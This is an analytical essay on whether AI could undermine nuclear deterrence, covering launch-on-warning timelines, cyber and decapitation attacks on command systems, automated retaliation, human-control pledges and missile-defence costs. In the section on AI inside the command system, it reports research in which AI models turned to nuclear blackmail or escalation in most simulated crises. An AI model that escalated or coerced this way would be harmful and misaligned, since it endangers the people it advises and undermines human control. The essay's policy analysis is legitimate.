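A state that wants to launch on warning must complete several steps in order. Sensors detect the attack, and officers assess whether it is real, who launched it and where it is heading. An authorized person then decides on a reply. The order goes out with codes that authenticate it, and crews receive it and launch. Pimpale adds that the missiles must fly a safe distance from their bases before the incoming warheads explode. Because each step depends on the one before, he argues, an attacker can defeat launch on warning by stopping or sufficiently delaying any one of them.

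Retaliation after the warheads have landed is harder to disrupt, because nobody needs a satellite to know that an attack has happened and the reply can wait for hours or days. It still requires someone with the authority to order it, a way to prove the order is genuine, and at least one working channel to a surviving weapon.

Nikita Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that the American nuclear command system consists of more than 150 separate systems, including infrared satellites, early-warning radars, detectors for nuclear explosions, fixed and mobile command centres, and communications on the ground and in space.

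### The minutes available

Pimpale estimates that a missile from a nearby submarine could arrive in 10 minutes, or under 5 for coastal targets, compared with half an hour for an intercontinental missile. Pimpale also estimates that leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess a warning and order a reply. The table uses these figures and assumes, for illustration, that satellites report a launch after two minutes and that it takes five minutes to send the order and get missiles into the air.

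| Minutes | Missile from another continent | Missile from a nearby submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 10 |
| Detection | 2 | 2 |
| Assessment and decision | 15 | 15 |
| Sending the order and launching | 5 | 5 |
| Time to spare | 8 | 12 too few |

To launch before the submarine's missiles arrive, leaders would have to decide in 3 minutes instead of 15. For an intercontinental missile, ground radars give only about 15 minutes of warning, because they can't see the warhead until it comes over the horizon. If leaders wait for radar to confirm the satellite report before they start to deliberate, 15 minutes of deliberation would use up all the remaining time.

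Leaders might need less time to decide. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that a president would have six minutes, though under the table's assumptions even that would be too long if a nearby submarine attacked. An attacker's submarines would also have to get into position unnoticed. Lieber and Press's simulated attack on Russia needed more than the eight or nine submarines the United States normally had at sea, and a rival that noticed the extra ones might have days of warning.

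The more a state relies on launching before an attack lands, the more it loses if its warning system fails. Pimpale collects evidence that American planners meant to wait. Under a 1981 directive, the United States would not rely on an irrevocable launch on warning, and in 1997 a White House official said the policy was to confirm actual detonations before retaliating. A country with hidden submarines can wait for that confirmation, but one that keeps most of its submarines in port and its launchers in garrison has much more to lose if the warning fails.

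### Killing the leaders, blinding the sensors, delaying the order

A decapitation strike kills the leaders who can order retaliation. Pimpale expects most states to need tens of minutes, probably more than 30, to transfer authority to a successor, and by then the silos would be destroyed. But the successor could still launch any surviving weapons, and the attacker would have killed the people it might want to bargain with. Kaysen's 1961 plan depended on Khrushchev surviving to accept terms.

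An attack on early-warning systems can cut off their data or falsify it. Cutting it off is hard to hide, because a sudden loss of sensors looks like the start of an attack. In 1967 a solar flare disabled American early-warning radars, and commanders at first took it for Soviet jamming. False data could be more useful to an attacker if it persuaded leaders that a real attack was a malfunction, or that another country had launched it. Leaders already have reasons to doubt their warning systems. In 1980 an aide telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, to report hundreds of incoming missiles. Brzezinski learned that it was a false alarm a minute before he planned to call the president. But a bungled deception might convince the victim too early that a real attack had begun.

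A more modest attack would only delay the order. On the table's figures, a delay of just over eight minutes would be enough for the attacker to destroy silo missiles before they could launch. Those missiles carry about 19 per cent of Russia's deployed long-range warheads and 23 per cent of America's. The same delay could also expose launchers in garrison and submarines in port, some of which might otherwise have fired from where they were. All of this assumes that the attacker's warheads are already in the air, because a late order works as well as a prompt one if the missiles are still intact when it arrives.

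The delay would have to last much longer to help against forces that have left their bases. Hunting missile submarines in a bastion could take months, and nobody is likely to block a great power's communications for that long, so a delay helps against submarines mainly if the attacker is already following them. On land, a delay could even hurt the attacker, since launchers it isn't watching continuously get harder to find every hour.

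### How states protect the order

To stop an order completely, an attacker has to block every channel. If a state has six independent ways to reach its forces and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of blocking each, the chance of blocking all six is 53 per cent. To raise that to 95 per cent, the attacker would need a chance of more than 99 per cent on each channel. These figures assume that the channels fail independently. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that states use systems with different frequencies and different software, where they use digital technology at all. If modernisation put several channels on the same software, one flaw might affect them all, and the attacker's odds would be far better.

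Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. Better detection would not make them more vulnerable, since the attacker may already know where they are. The people inside would find it harder to get a message out than to survive. Airborne command posts survive by moving, and the United States kept one in the air around the clock from 1961 to 1990. An aircraft flying at 10 kilometres is below the horizon of any ground radar more than about 400 kilometres away. Radar satellites that can track aircraft would weaken that protection, and Winter-Levy thinks AI might help an attacker target both airborne command posts and mobile command posts on land. He still expects deep bunkers and command aircraft to survive plausible improvements in weapons.

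Each British missile submarine carries a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister in case no order ever comes. If the commander concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country, he or she opens the letter, which may contain an instruction to retaliate or to hold fire. Officials destroy the letters unopened when a prime minister leaves office, so nobody else knows what they said. An attacker can't know which instruction the letter contains. Cutting off all communication with the submarine would not prevent retaliation under the letter, and might make it more likely. The arrangement depends on the single submarine on patrol staying hidden.

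The Soviet Union addressed the same problem with Perimeter, which Western writers often call Dead Hand. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), once someone had turned it on, it monitored radiation, ground tremors and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them, it checked for a working link to the leadership, and if there was none, it transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

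Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that Perimeter was designed to retaliate automatically, but Schwartz and Horowitz call it semiautonomous, and Pimpale writes that people in the bunker would decide whether to retaliate. Pimpale cites an interview with Andrian Danilevich, a retired Soviet general, who said that planners briefly considered full automation but rejected it because the risk of accidental war was too great. Valery Yarynich, an officer who worked on the system, later argued that it made the Soviet Union safer, because leaders who were sure of retaliation had less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. A Russian general said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service.

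A government can also authorise commanders in advance to launch if they lose contact with it. Schwartz and Horowitz note that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances. Delegation makes decapitation less useful, but it gives more people the power to start a nuclear war.

### What AI hacking adds

Pimpale thinks AI would help more directly with cyber attack than with any other way of slowing a launch on warning, because cyber attack depends almost entirely on software and intelligence. He also calls it the hardest method to guarantee. In his view most of the other tools already exist, such as submarine missiles that arrive with little notice, and he regards slowing a launch on warning as the part of a disarming strike that depends least on AI.

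By 2026, the leading AI models could find and exploit flaws in ordinary software and carry out many stages of a simulated intrusion with little human help. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called Chinese AI models "dangerous" and said attackers were using them, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

However, results from practice networks are weak evidence about nuclear command systems. Designers of a practice network normally include at least one way in, and a model that fails can usually try again. Often nobody is defending the network during the test. Nuclear command networks are secret, closely guarded and cut off from the internet as far as possible, and some of their equipment is analogue or very old. Until 2019, part of the American system for sending launch orders used eight-inch floppy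 disks.

A network can be attacked even if it is isolated from the internet. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant whose control systems had no direct internet connection. But its makers reportedly tested it on copies of the centrifuges, and they could tolerate partial failures because the sabotage went on for months. An attack on a nuclear command system would have to work at the minute chosen for the strikes on the weapons.

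The attacker's planners could not rehearse the attack on the real target, because a trial might look like the start of a first strike. They could build a model of the network, but Winter-Levy points out that a simulation is only as good as the attacker's knowledge, which secrecy limits. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a method works at least 99 times in 100, they would need about 300 trials without a failure, on copies that might differ from the real network in some important detail. A superhuman AI could probably infer more than people can from scraps of information about a rival's system, but not a change the defenders made the week before.

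The attacker would also need to break in early and stay in, risking discovery every day. It is unclear whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. Defenders have their own code and can test it as often as they like, but a state whose AI is years behind may miss flaws that its rival's AI can find. That state could still fall back on simpler equipment, though its command system would be slower.

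### When an intrusion looks like a first strike

A state that finds an intruder in its nuclear command network may not be able to tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing to disable the network. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, has argued since 2018 that the danger grows when conventional and nuclear forces share warning and communication systems, a condition he calls entanglement. American early-warning satellites, for example, also support defences against conventional missiles. An enemy would therefore have a reason to attack them in a conventional war, but Washington might conclude that a nuclear attack was coming.

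The United States and Russia have both warned that they might respond to an attack on their nuclear command systems with nuclear weapons. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review listed attacks on nuclear command and warning systems among the non-nuclear attacks that could lead to nuclear use. Russian policy has included a similar condition since 2020.

AI could make such mistakes more likely in a conventional war. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026), who directs the Arms Control Association, warns that autonomous weapons following AI-made targeting plans might strike nuclear-related infrastructure and provoke nuclear retaliation. A program that ranks targets by their value in that war could easily choose a command post without anyone noticing that it also serves nuclear forces. Kimball writes that India attacked such infrastructure during its 2025 war with Pakistan. Indian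 missiles did hit an air base in Rawalpindi close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's arsenal, but there is no public evidence that AI chose the target, and Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons.

A government that suspected an adversary of preparing a nuclear first strike would not need proof to act. The KGB's VRYAN programme, which looked for signs of such a strike, relied on far weaker evidence than an intruder in the launch network. In peacetime, the government would most likely send submarines to sea and move launchers out of garrison, and the attacker would lose its best chance of a disarming strike. During a war, leaders whose silo-based missiles might be destroyed within the hour could decide to fire first.

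### AI inside the command system

As decision time shrinks, some writers have proposed leaving part of the decision to machines. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, argued that the United States should develop its own Dead Hand because they feared that faster and stealthier missiles would leave a president too little time. They suggested an AI system that would detect an attack, decide how to respond and direct the forces, with responses chosen in advance. In the table's submarine case, such a system could cut the 15 minutes for assessment and decision to seconds.

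Automation would also remove the chance for a person to notice a mistake. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for American missile launches, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning to be a false alarm. An automated system might have judged correctly too, but nobody could have much confidence in that. No nuclear missile attack has taken place, so engineers would have to train and test the system on simulated ones, and a rival would have a strong incentive to look for inputs that fooled it.

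Another argument for automation is that it makes threats more believable, because a machine will do what it was programmed to do, while a leader may not carry out a suicidal threat. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on British members of parliament and two samples of the British public, using a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens countries that help it. Explicit nuclear threats were more credible and effective than vague ones, whether or not a machine would carry them out. There was some evidence in all three groups that automation added to this effect, but the results were inconsistent. The public, unlike the members of parliament, also thought automated threats were more likely to lead to accidental nuclear use, and such threats increased public support for military spending.

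Answers to a written scenario are weak evidence of how a cabinet would act in a real crisis. Schwartz and Horowitz's results suggest why a state might be tempted to adopt automated launch, though the two do not recommend it.

AI is more likely to enter command systems as an adviser. Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that American warning systems are already semi-automated and that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. If software identified a false alarm two minutes sooner, leaders would have two more minutes to think. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) return to their 2024 argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks.

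Kimball worries that commanders under pressure may choose from a menu of options written by an algorithm without looking for others. People tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement, although AI systems often sound confident when they are wrong. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* cites research from King's College London in which advanced AI models turned to nuclear blackmail or escalation in 95 per cent of simulated crises. This result is a reason for caution about using general-purpose models as crisis advisers, though models playing a game may behave differently from a system that a military has built and tested for the job.

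### What states have promised

The nuclear powers that have spoken on the subject mostly agree that a person should make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control that decision. India took the same position in a UN disarmament debate in October 2026, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

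Donald Trump and Xi went further when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026, if Bessent's account is right. According to AsiaOne, he said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, according to WFTV's *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says*. In the Chinese account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi urged the two countries to keep AI under human control. Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration at the summit. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the text, which promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but does not mention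 AI.

The nuclear powers have been more reluctant to accept rules written by others. Pravda.Ru reports that none of them supported a December 2025 UN General Assembly resolution calling for exclusive human control over nuclear command systems, and that they criticized its language as vague.

Kimball calls the principle of a "human in the loop" necessary but insufficient, because states have not agreed on definitions, rules or ways to hold anyone to account. He proposes regular reports on AI in nuclear operations, independent audits, and automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading towards nuclear escalation. A president with three minutes to approve an AI system's assessment is in the loop but has little chance of finding an error in it. A promise of human control also doesn't prevent a state from breaking into a rival's command system, since a human can order the attack.

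## Missile defence against a weakened retaliation

Even if an attacker hit a rival's weapons and command system together, the rival would probably have some missiles left to fire, and the attacker would need missile defences to stop them. The United States has worked on missile defence for more than 65 years and spent about $400 billion on it, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study of how well the country could defend itself against North Korea. It can still hope to stop about a dozen warheads at most. AI might make interceptors much cheaper, but a rival can add warheads and decoys cheaply too.

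### Boost, midcourse and terminal phases

An intercontinental missile flies in three phases. In the boost phase, its engines burn for three to five minutes and produce a bright plume that satellites can detect. In the midcourse phase, the warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes, along with the spent final stage and anything else the missile has released. The terminal phase begins when the warhead falls back into the atmosphere, at an altitude of about 100 kilometres, and lasts less than a minute.

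During boost, the missile is a single large target that has not yet released decoys, but an interceptor has to be within a few hundred kilometres to catch it. A hit on the booster may also leave the warhead intact to fall short, perhaps on a third country. In the terminal phase, air slows light decoys and exposes the real warhead, but an interceptor can protect only the area around its launcher. The midcourse phase allows the most time for interception, and a few bases can cover a whole country, so the United States designed its main defence for that phase.

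Decoys are the main weakness of midcourse defence. Space has no air to slow light objects, so a balloon of metal-coated plastic follows the same path as a heavy warhead. The American Physical Society describes how an attacker can also put the warhead inside a balloon. The defender then can't pick out the warhead by its appearance, and has to shoot at every balloon or guess.

The defender could use AI to look for small differences in how warheads and decoys cool or wobble. But the rival can heat or spin its balloon decoys, and it can keep its best decoys out of flight tests, so the defender would have to train its algorithms on guesses about them. A more promising idea from the 1980s was to push each object with a beam and see how far it moved, since a balloon would move much further than a warhead, but nobody has built a working system. A rival could also explode one warhead high above the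 atmosphere. A one-megaton explosion at 400 kilometres would create a cloud of charged gas more than 400 kilometres across, and many radars could not track warheads behind it.

### What 44 interceptors can do

The United States now defends its continental territory with 44 interceptors, 40 in Alaska and four in California. Each carries a small craft that steers into a warhead and destroys it by collision. Pimpale estimates that each interceptor has a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. If crews fire four at each warhead, the chance that all four miss is 0.45⁴, or 4.1 per cent, so each warhead has a 95.9 per cent chance of being stopped. At that rate, 44 interceptors can engage 11 warheads, with none left for a twelfth. The chance of stopping all 11 is 0.959¹¹, or 63 per cent.

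The 55 per cent matches the system's first 20 intercept tests, 11 of which were hits. A success in December 2023 raised the record to 12 in 21, or 57 per cent. Global Network Against Weapons and Nuclear Power in Space's *Hubble, bubble, toil, and trouble* also gives 57 per cent and credits the figure to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, a group that supports missile defence. At that rate, the chance of stopping all 11 warheads rises to 68 per cent. But 21 tests are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The record is compatible with a true rate from about 34 to 78 per cent, which puts the chance of stopping all 11 between 10 and 97 per cent.

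The assumption that the four shots are independent is a bigger problem. Interceptors that share a design flaw, or can't distinguish a warhead from a balloon decoy, will tend to miss together. If all four always hit or missed together, four shots would be no better than one, and the chance of stopping all 11 warheads would fall to about one in 700. Firing a second interceptor only if the first missed would save interceptors, but the United States has never tested the system that way. If each warhead came with four convincing decoys, there would be enough interceptors for only two warheads.

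The Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency disagreed with the first edition of the physicists' study, according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022). The agency may have secret data on decoys that support its view, but outsiders cannot check them.

### Why defence from space takes thousands of interceptors

Most Russian and Chinese silos are too far inland for interceptors on ships or foreign soil to reach a missile during boost. Interceptors in orbit pass over every country, but each one is within reach of a given launch site for only a few minutes at a time. A defender therefore has to keep many interceptors in orbit so that one is always in range. Planners call the number in orbit for each one in range the absentee ratio.

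Stopping a single Hwasong-18, North Korea's solid-fuel intercontinental missile, could take over 1,600 space interceptors, according to a widely repeated claim. The figure comes from the physicists' study, which gives "at least 1600" assuming no time to decide whether to fire. With 30 seconds to decide, the number rises to 3,600. The study also gives about 1,600 for a salvo of four Hwasong-15s, older liquid-fuel missiles that burn for longer, so the two results are easy to confuse.

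The study assumes that satellites detect the Hwasong-18 30 seconds after launch and need another 15 to work out its path, so the interceptor leaves at 45 seconds and has to hit the missile by 165 seconds, just before the engines burn out. An interceptor that accelerates at ten times the force of gravity to 4 kilometres a second covers about 400 kilometres in those 120 seconds, so it can reach anywhere within a circle of about 500,000 square kilometres. Orbits that reach 45 degrees north and south pass over about 360 million square kilometres, or about 720 such circles. The study's figure is about twice that, mainly because the circles have to overlap to prevent gaps at any time.

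Thirty seconds of decision time cuts each interceptor's reach to about 280 kilometres. Because the area an interceptor can cover shrinks with the square of its reach, even this short delay roughly doubles the size of the constellation needed.

| Missile | Time to decide | Interceptors for one missile | Interceptors for ten launched together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwasong-15 | none | 400 | 4,000 |
| Hwasong-15 | 30 seconds | 500 | 5,500 |
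| Hwasong-18 | none | 1,600 | 16,000 |
| Hwasong-18 | 30 seconds | 3,600 | 36,000 |

The number of interceptors needed grows with the size of the salvo because each interceptor works only once. If the missiles came more than about 200 seconds apart, fresh interceptors would move into place between them, and a smaller constellation could intercept them one at a time. The study assumes that no interceptor fails and that the defender leaves Alaska and the northern cities undefended.

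AI could shorten the delay before firing. If interceptors fired at 15 seconds instead of 45, their reach would grow to about 520 kilometres and the constellation could shrink by about 40 per cent. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) points out that such a system would leave people no time to decide and might attack a peaceful space launch.

The rival can also shorten the time by building missiles that burn faster. The physicist Richard Garwin argued in 1990 that a solid-fuel missile could burn out in 100 seconds with only 5 per cent more weight. Stein and colleagues calculate that stopping just four such missiles from one North Korean base would take more than 5,000 interceptors flying at 4 kilometres a second and launched after 30 seconds. Their model assumes that interceptors reach full speed instantly. With the acceleration used in the physicists' study, the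 number would roughly double.

### Golden Dome

In January 2025, Donald Trump ordered a new national missile defence, now called Golden Dome, to protect the United States against every kind of missile from any enemy. The order called for interceptors in space. Trump expected the system to be "fully operational before the end of my term", which ends in January 2029, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026).

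The current plan is more modest. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that the first stage, due by 2028, would mostly connect weapons the military already has. It is meant to deter a decapitation strike or a small attack by a rogue state, according to *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028* (El Cronista). A second stage, due by 2035, would add directed-energy weapons and new sensors. The first large tests checked software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (DefenseScoop, 2026).

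The Space Force has given 12 companies contracts worth $3.2 billion to develop space interceptors, and wants to demonstrate the technology by 2028. Late in 2026 the Pentagon dropped SpaceX and two other companies from the contest to write the control software, and two more from the contest to develop the launch mechanism, according to a Bloomberg story relayed in The Insider's *SpaceX исключили из конкурса на разработку одного из ключевых компонентов системы ПРО*. Anduril, Lockheed Martin and True Anomaly are still competing to build the interceptors. Guetlein had told Congress in April that the final design might not include space interceptors because of their cost, according to Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026).

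The cost estimates differ widely because they describe different systems. Trump first gave a price of $175 billion, and Guetlein now says about $185 billion through 2035. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system that would roughly meet the order's requirements would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The Pentagon has published too little for the CBO to estimate the cost of the actual design. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* explains that Guetlein's system may be smaller, or that other parts of the defence budget may pay for some of its cost.

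CBO's hypothetical system includes 7,800 interceptors in orbit, enough to fire two shots at each of ten missiles launched almost together. These interceptors account for $743 billion of the system's total cost. Each costs $22 million and falls out of orbit after about five years, so the Pentagon would have to buy about 30,000 over 20 years. On the ground, the system has shorter-range layers and, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Secrecy Poses Challenge for Estimating Costs*, three sites with 60 long-range interceptors each. CBO concluded that Russia or China could overwhelm the system with the missiles they already have.

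The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argues that a layered missile defence with interceptors in space is "achievable today" and should help guarantee America's own second strike. Defences that protect silos and leaders make retaliation more certain and so strengthen MAD. But interceptors in orbit could also shoot down a rival's retaliation, and the rival cannot know which use Washington intends.

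### Whether AI reverses the cost-exchange ratio

Pimpale considers missile defence essential to a disarming strike, because even a good strike would miss some weapons. He proposes thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in space, which he thinks a state with an AI lead could afford. In his example, an interceptor costs $10 million and a missile $1 million, so the defender starts at a ten-to-one cost disadvantage.

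Defending against missiles from space costs far more than building the missiles. Physicists estimate that one more intercontinental missile would cost a rival about $20 million and force the defender to spend about 1,000 times as much. On Congressional Budget Office (CBO) figures, the defender spends $74 billion for each missile it can engage at once, or about 3,700 times the price of the missile. These ratios are somewhat too high, since the $20 million leaves out the warhead, the silo and the crew. Even so, if the defender's costs fell tenfold, defence would still cost far more than attack.

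Ground-based interceptors come much closer to matching the price of the missile. The kill vehicle on one of today's interceptors costs about $60 million, so four cost $240 million, or 12 times as much as the $20 million missile. A tenfold fall would bring the cost of four to $24 million, about the same as the missile. Decoys would remain a problem, because if a convincing balloon cost $100,000, the defender would still spend 240 times as much to shoot at it. Cheap interceptors would not help much in midcourse until AI could distinguish warheads from decoys.

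At CBO's price, Pimpale's 100,000 satellites would cost $2.2 trillion, and replacing a fifth of them each year would cost another $440 billion, nearly half the recent American defence budget. If costs fell tenfold, the yearly bill would be $44 billion, which the United States could certainly afford. If they fell threefold, which his evidence supports better, the bill would be about $150 billion, a heavy expense but perhaps an acceptable one for a government that thought it was escaping MAD.

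Launch costs are no longer the main obstacle to space-based missile defence. Earlier studies priced launch at around $10,000 a pound (about $22,000 a kilogram), according to Defense News' *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (2025). CBO assumes $500 a kilogram, and at that price launch is less than 5 per cent of the cost of the space layer. No rocket is that cheap yet. At SpaceX's current commercial price of about $4,200 a kilogram, launching 100,000 satellites of 600 kilograms each would cost about $250 billion.

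This supports Pimpale's argument, because most of the remaining cost is in designing and building the satellites, where he expects AI to save most. The physicists estimate that mass-produced Starlink satellites cost about $3 million a tonne including launch, against the $32 million to $54 million a tonne they assume for interceptors. They add that the Pentagon has never achieved such savings on a whole system, and that cheap commercial hardware may fail too often for missile defence. The estimates that Stein and colleagues collected for a space interceptor run from $1.3 million to more than $110 million each, so the uncertainty is far larger than the roughly tenfold saving Pimpale expects from AI.

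A rival could also attack the constellation. A 1990 study at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, found that small ground-launched missiles could destroy undefended space interceptors at about a fortieth of their cost. Russia has lasers that can dazzle satellites, and American officials say it is working on a nuclear weapon for use in orbit. In December 2026 the Pentagon confirmed that China had recently tested a weapon in space, which Reuters described as able to attack other satellites, according to ETV Bharat's *Pentagon Says China Recently Tested Space Weapon* (2026). The rival could also use up interceptors by launching cheap unarmed rockets with plumes like a missile's.

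The rival would be able to see all of this. One hundred thousand satellites would weigh about 60,000 tonnes. Launching them would take 600 flights of a rocket that could carry 100 tonnes, and replacements would take another 120 flights a year. Pimpale suggests that a state could hide weapons in orbit by passing them off as something like a data centre. That might work for the satellites, but the state would also have to test interceptors against boosting missiles, and those tests are much harder to disguise.

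### Defence behind a first strike

CBO and the physicists both ask whether a defence could stop an attack by a rival whose forces are intact. After a disarming strike, the defence would face far fewer missiles. A defence that stopped 90 per cent of Russia's 1,796 deployed warheads would let about 180 through, enough to destroy the defending country. If a first strike had destroyed 99 per cent of them, the same defence would let through about two. Defence therefore matters most as a backstop to a first strike, and rivals worry even about systems that could never stop a full attack.

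A first strike also changes the cost-exchange ratio. If it destroys 95 per cent of the rival's missiles, the rival has to build 20 more to add one to its retaliation, so each added missile costs it $400 million instead of $20 million. The table shows how much the leading state would have to spend on space interceptors for each dollar its rival spent, starting from CBO's prices.

| Share of missiles the first strike destroys | Rival's cost for one more surviving missile | Today's prices | Ten times cheaper | A hundred times cheaper |
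|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 million | $3,700 | $370 | $37 |
| 95% | $400 million | $190 | $19 | $1.90 |
| 99% | $2 billion | $37 | $3.70 | $0.37 |

The ratio reverses only in the last cell, which combines a nearly perfect strike with interceptors a hundred times cheaper than CBO expects. The table leaves out the extra warheads the leader would need to hit the new missiles, and it assumes that all the surviving missiles launch together. The second assumption favours the rival, because a force that had lost its commanders might launch its missiles minutes or hours apart, which would give the constellation time to refill.

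A surviving submarine is harder to defend against because it can fire all its missiles within a few minutes. Suppose a Russian submarine carries 16 missiles with 54 warheads in total, and the missiles burn for about as long as a Hwasong-18. To cover the Barents Sea, the interceptors' orbits would have to reach about 75 degrees north, which would spread the interceptors over about 37 per cent more of the Earth. One shot at each missile would then require about 35,000 interceptors in orbit, so Pimpale's 100,000 would allow nearly three. If each shot had an independent 80 per cent chance of success, one shot at each missile would let through about three missiles, carrying some 11 warheads. With three shots at each, a missile would get through in about one in eight such attacks.

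On paper, then, a constellation of that size could do what Pimpale wants if it fired automatically, nobody had attacked it, and the rival had kept its slower-burning missiles. A rival with years of warning could prepare to attack the constellation and switch to faster-burning missiles. The 44 ground interceptors, which are useless against a full Russian attack, would also be of some use against 11 leftover warheads, but only if the warheads came without good decoys.

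### Weapons that avoid the interceptors

All of these defences work best against ballistic missiles, but warheads can be delivered in other ways. Russia is developing several, which Vladimir Putin has presented as answers to American missile defence. Poseidon, its nuclear-powered torpedo, would need more than three days to cross 8,000 kilometres of ocean at an assumed 100 kilometres an hour, but retaliation doesn't have to be quick. Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile with a very long range. Ordinary cruise missiles fly low enough to stay below the horizon of most ground radars until they are close. A ship near the coast could fire them or short-range ballistic missiles.

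Hypersonic gliders ride a rocket up, then glide and steer through the upper atmosphere. Midcourse interceptors work only in space, so they can't hit a glider once it is in the atmosphere. Interceptors in orbit could still hit its rocket during boost, as CBO's space layer is meant to do. Russia's new Sarmat missile could avoid American radars by attacking over the South Pole, which Putin says is within its range. Its route would make no difference to a boost-phase defence.

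Most of these weapons still have to survive the first strike. Poseidon needs a specially built submarine, and Russia has very few. Russia's air-launched cruise missiles depend on bombers that spend most of peacetime parked at known bases. These weapons make an attacker's defences less useful but are no harder to destroy on the ground, so they help a rival most if it disperses them early.

A nuclear device smuggled into the attacker's country would avoid both the strike and the interceptors. But a government would have to put it there before the war and leave it under the control of agents abroad for years. If the other side found it, the discovery might start a war. The device would also deter the other side only if they had some reason to believe it was there.

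## Whether the threatened side can adapt in time

Weapons that avoid interceptors, like every other countermeasure, protect a state only if it has built and dispersed them before its rival is ready to strike. Premise 4 of the argument against MAD is that the threatened state would run out of time. MAD fails only if the attacker turns its technical advance into deployed forces faster than the defender can repair its own.

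If the attacker advances faster than the defender can adapt, the result is what Winter-Levy described to 80,000 Hours as a window of vulnerability, which lasts until the defender has fixed its weaknesses. The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* imagines the United States acquiring modern intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers. Washington would have been strongly tempted to strike before Moscow diversified its forces. In reality, each improvement came slowly enough for the other side to respond.

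The length of a window depends on three times. Let B be the time the leader needs to build its new forces, D the time before the rival recognises the danger, and R the time the rival then needs for repairs. Then

length of window = D + R − B

Suppose space interceptors take four years to build, the rival notices after six months, and its repairs take three years. The repairs are finished six months before the interceptors, so no window opens. Suppose instead that new software finds launchers in images the leader already collects. If the software takes one year to develop, the rival notices two years after development starts, and repairs again take three years, the window lasts four years. The leader also has to realise that the window is open and trust that it is. Winter-Levy expects testing, new doctrine and bureaucratic change to take much longer than the breakthrough itself. If they took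 two years, they would use up half of the four-year window.

### Months of lead and years of building

Pimpale estimates B at two to five years from when a state has a sufficient AI lead. But he also thinks the missile defence needed for a disarming strike would take three to five years to build, so three to five years seems the better estimate for the whole effort.

Measured AI leads are much shorter. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November 2026 that the gap could widen to nine months because of tighter controls on chips and on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

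Months are a more useful measure of the AI gap here than benchmark scores, because they show when the rival would have the AI the leader began with. Benchmark scores make the race look closer, but a percentage gives little idea of how long the trailing country needs to catch up, and it depends heavily on the test. According to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models only 3 per cent behind in October, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. Business Today (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index as finding that the gap had "effectively closed". But on the index that Tom's Hardware used in November, the best Chinese public model scored 47 and the best American one 65, a gap of 28 per cent.

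The table shows how long the rival could use that AI before the leader's forces were ready.

| Leader's head start in AI | Forces ready in 2 years | Forces ready in 3 years | Forces ready in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 17 months | 29 months | 53 months |
| 14 months | 10 months | 22 months | 46 months |
| 3 years | none | none | 24 months |

The leader's AI would keep improving while the rival adapted, so the rival would still be behind. It might not need to catch up, though, because many ways of hiding weapons require no advanced AI.

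Most Cold War repairs took between four and 15 years, longer than the times in the table, often because they required new submarines and missiles to be designed. Some other repairs are much faster. China began building its new silo fields in 2020 and had 270 silos by early 2022, though it may not have filled most of them. Sending more submarines to sea or moving launchers out of garrison can take only days or weeks if the warheads are available.

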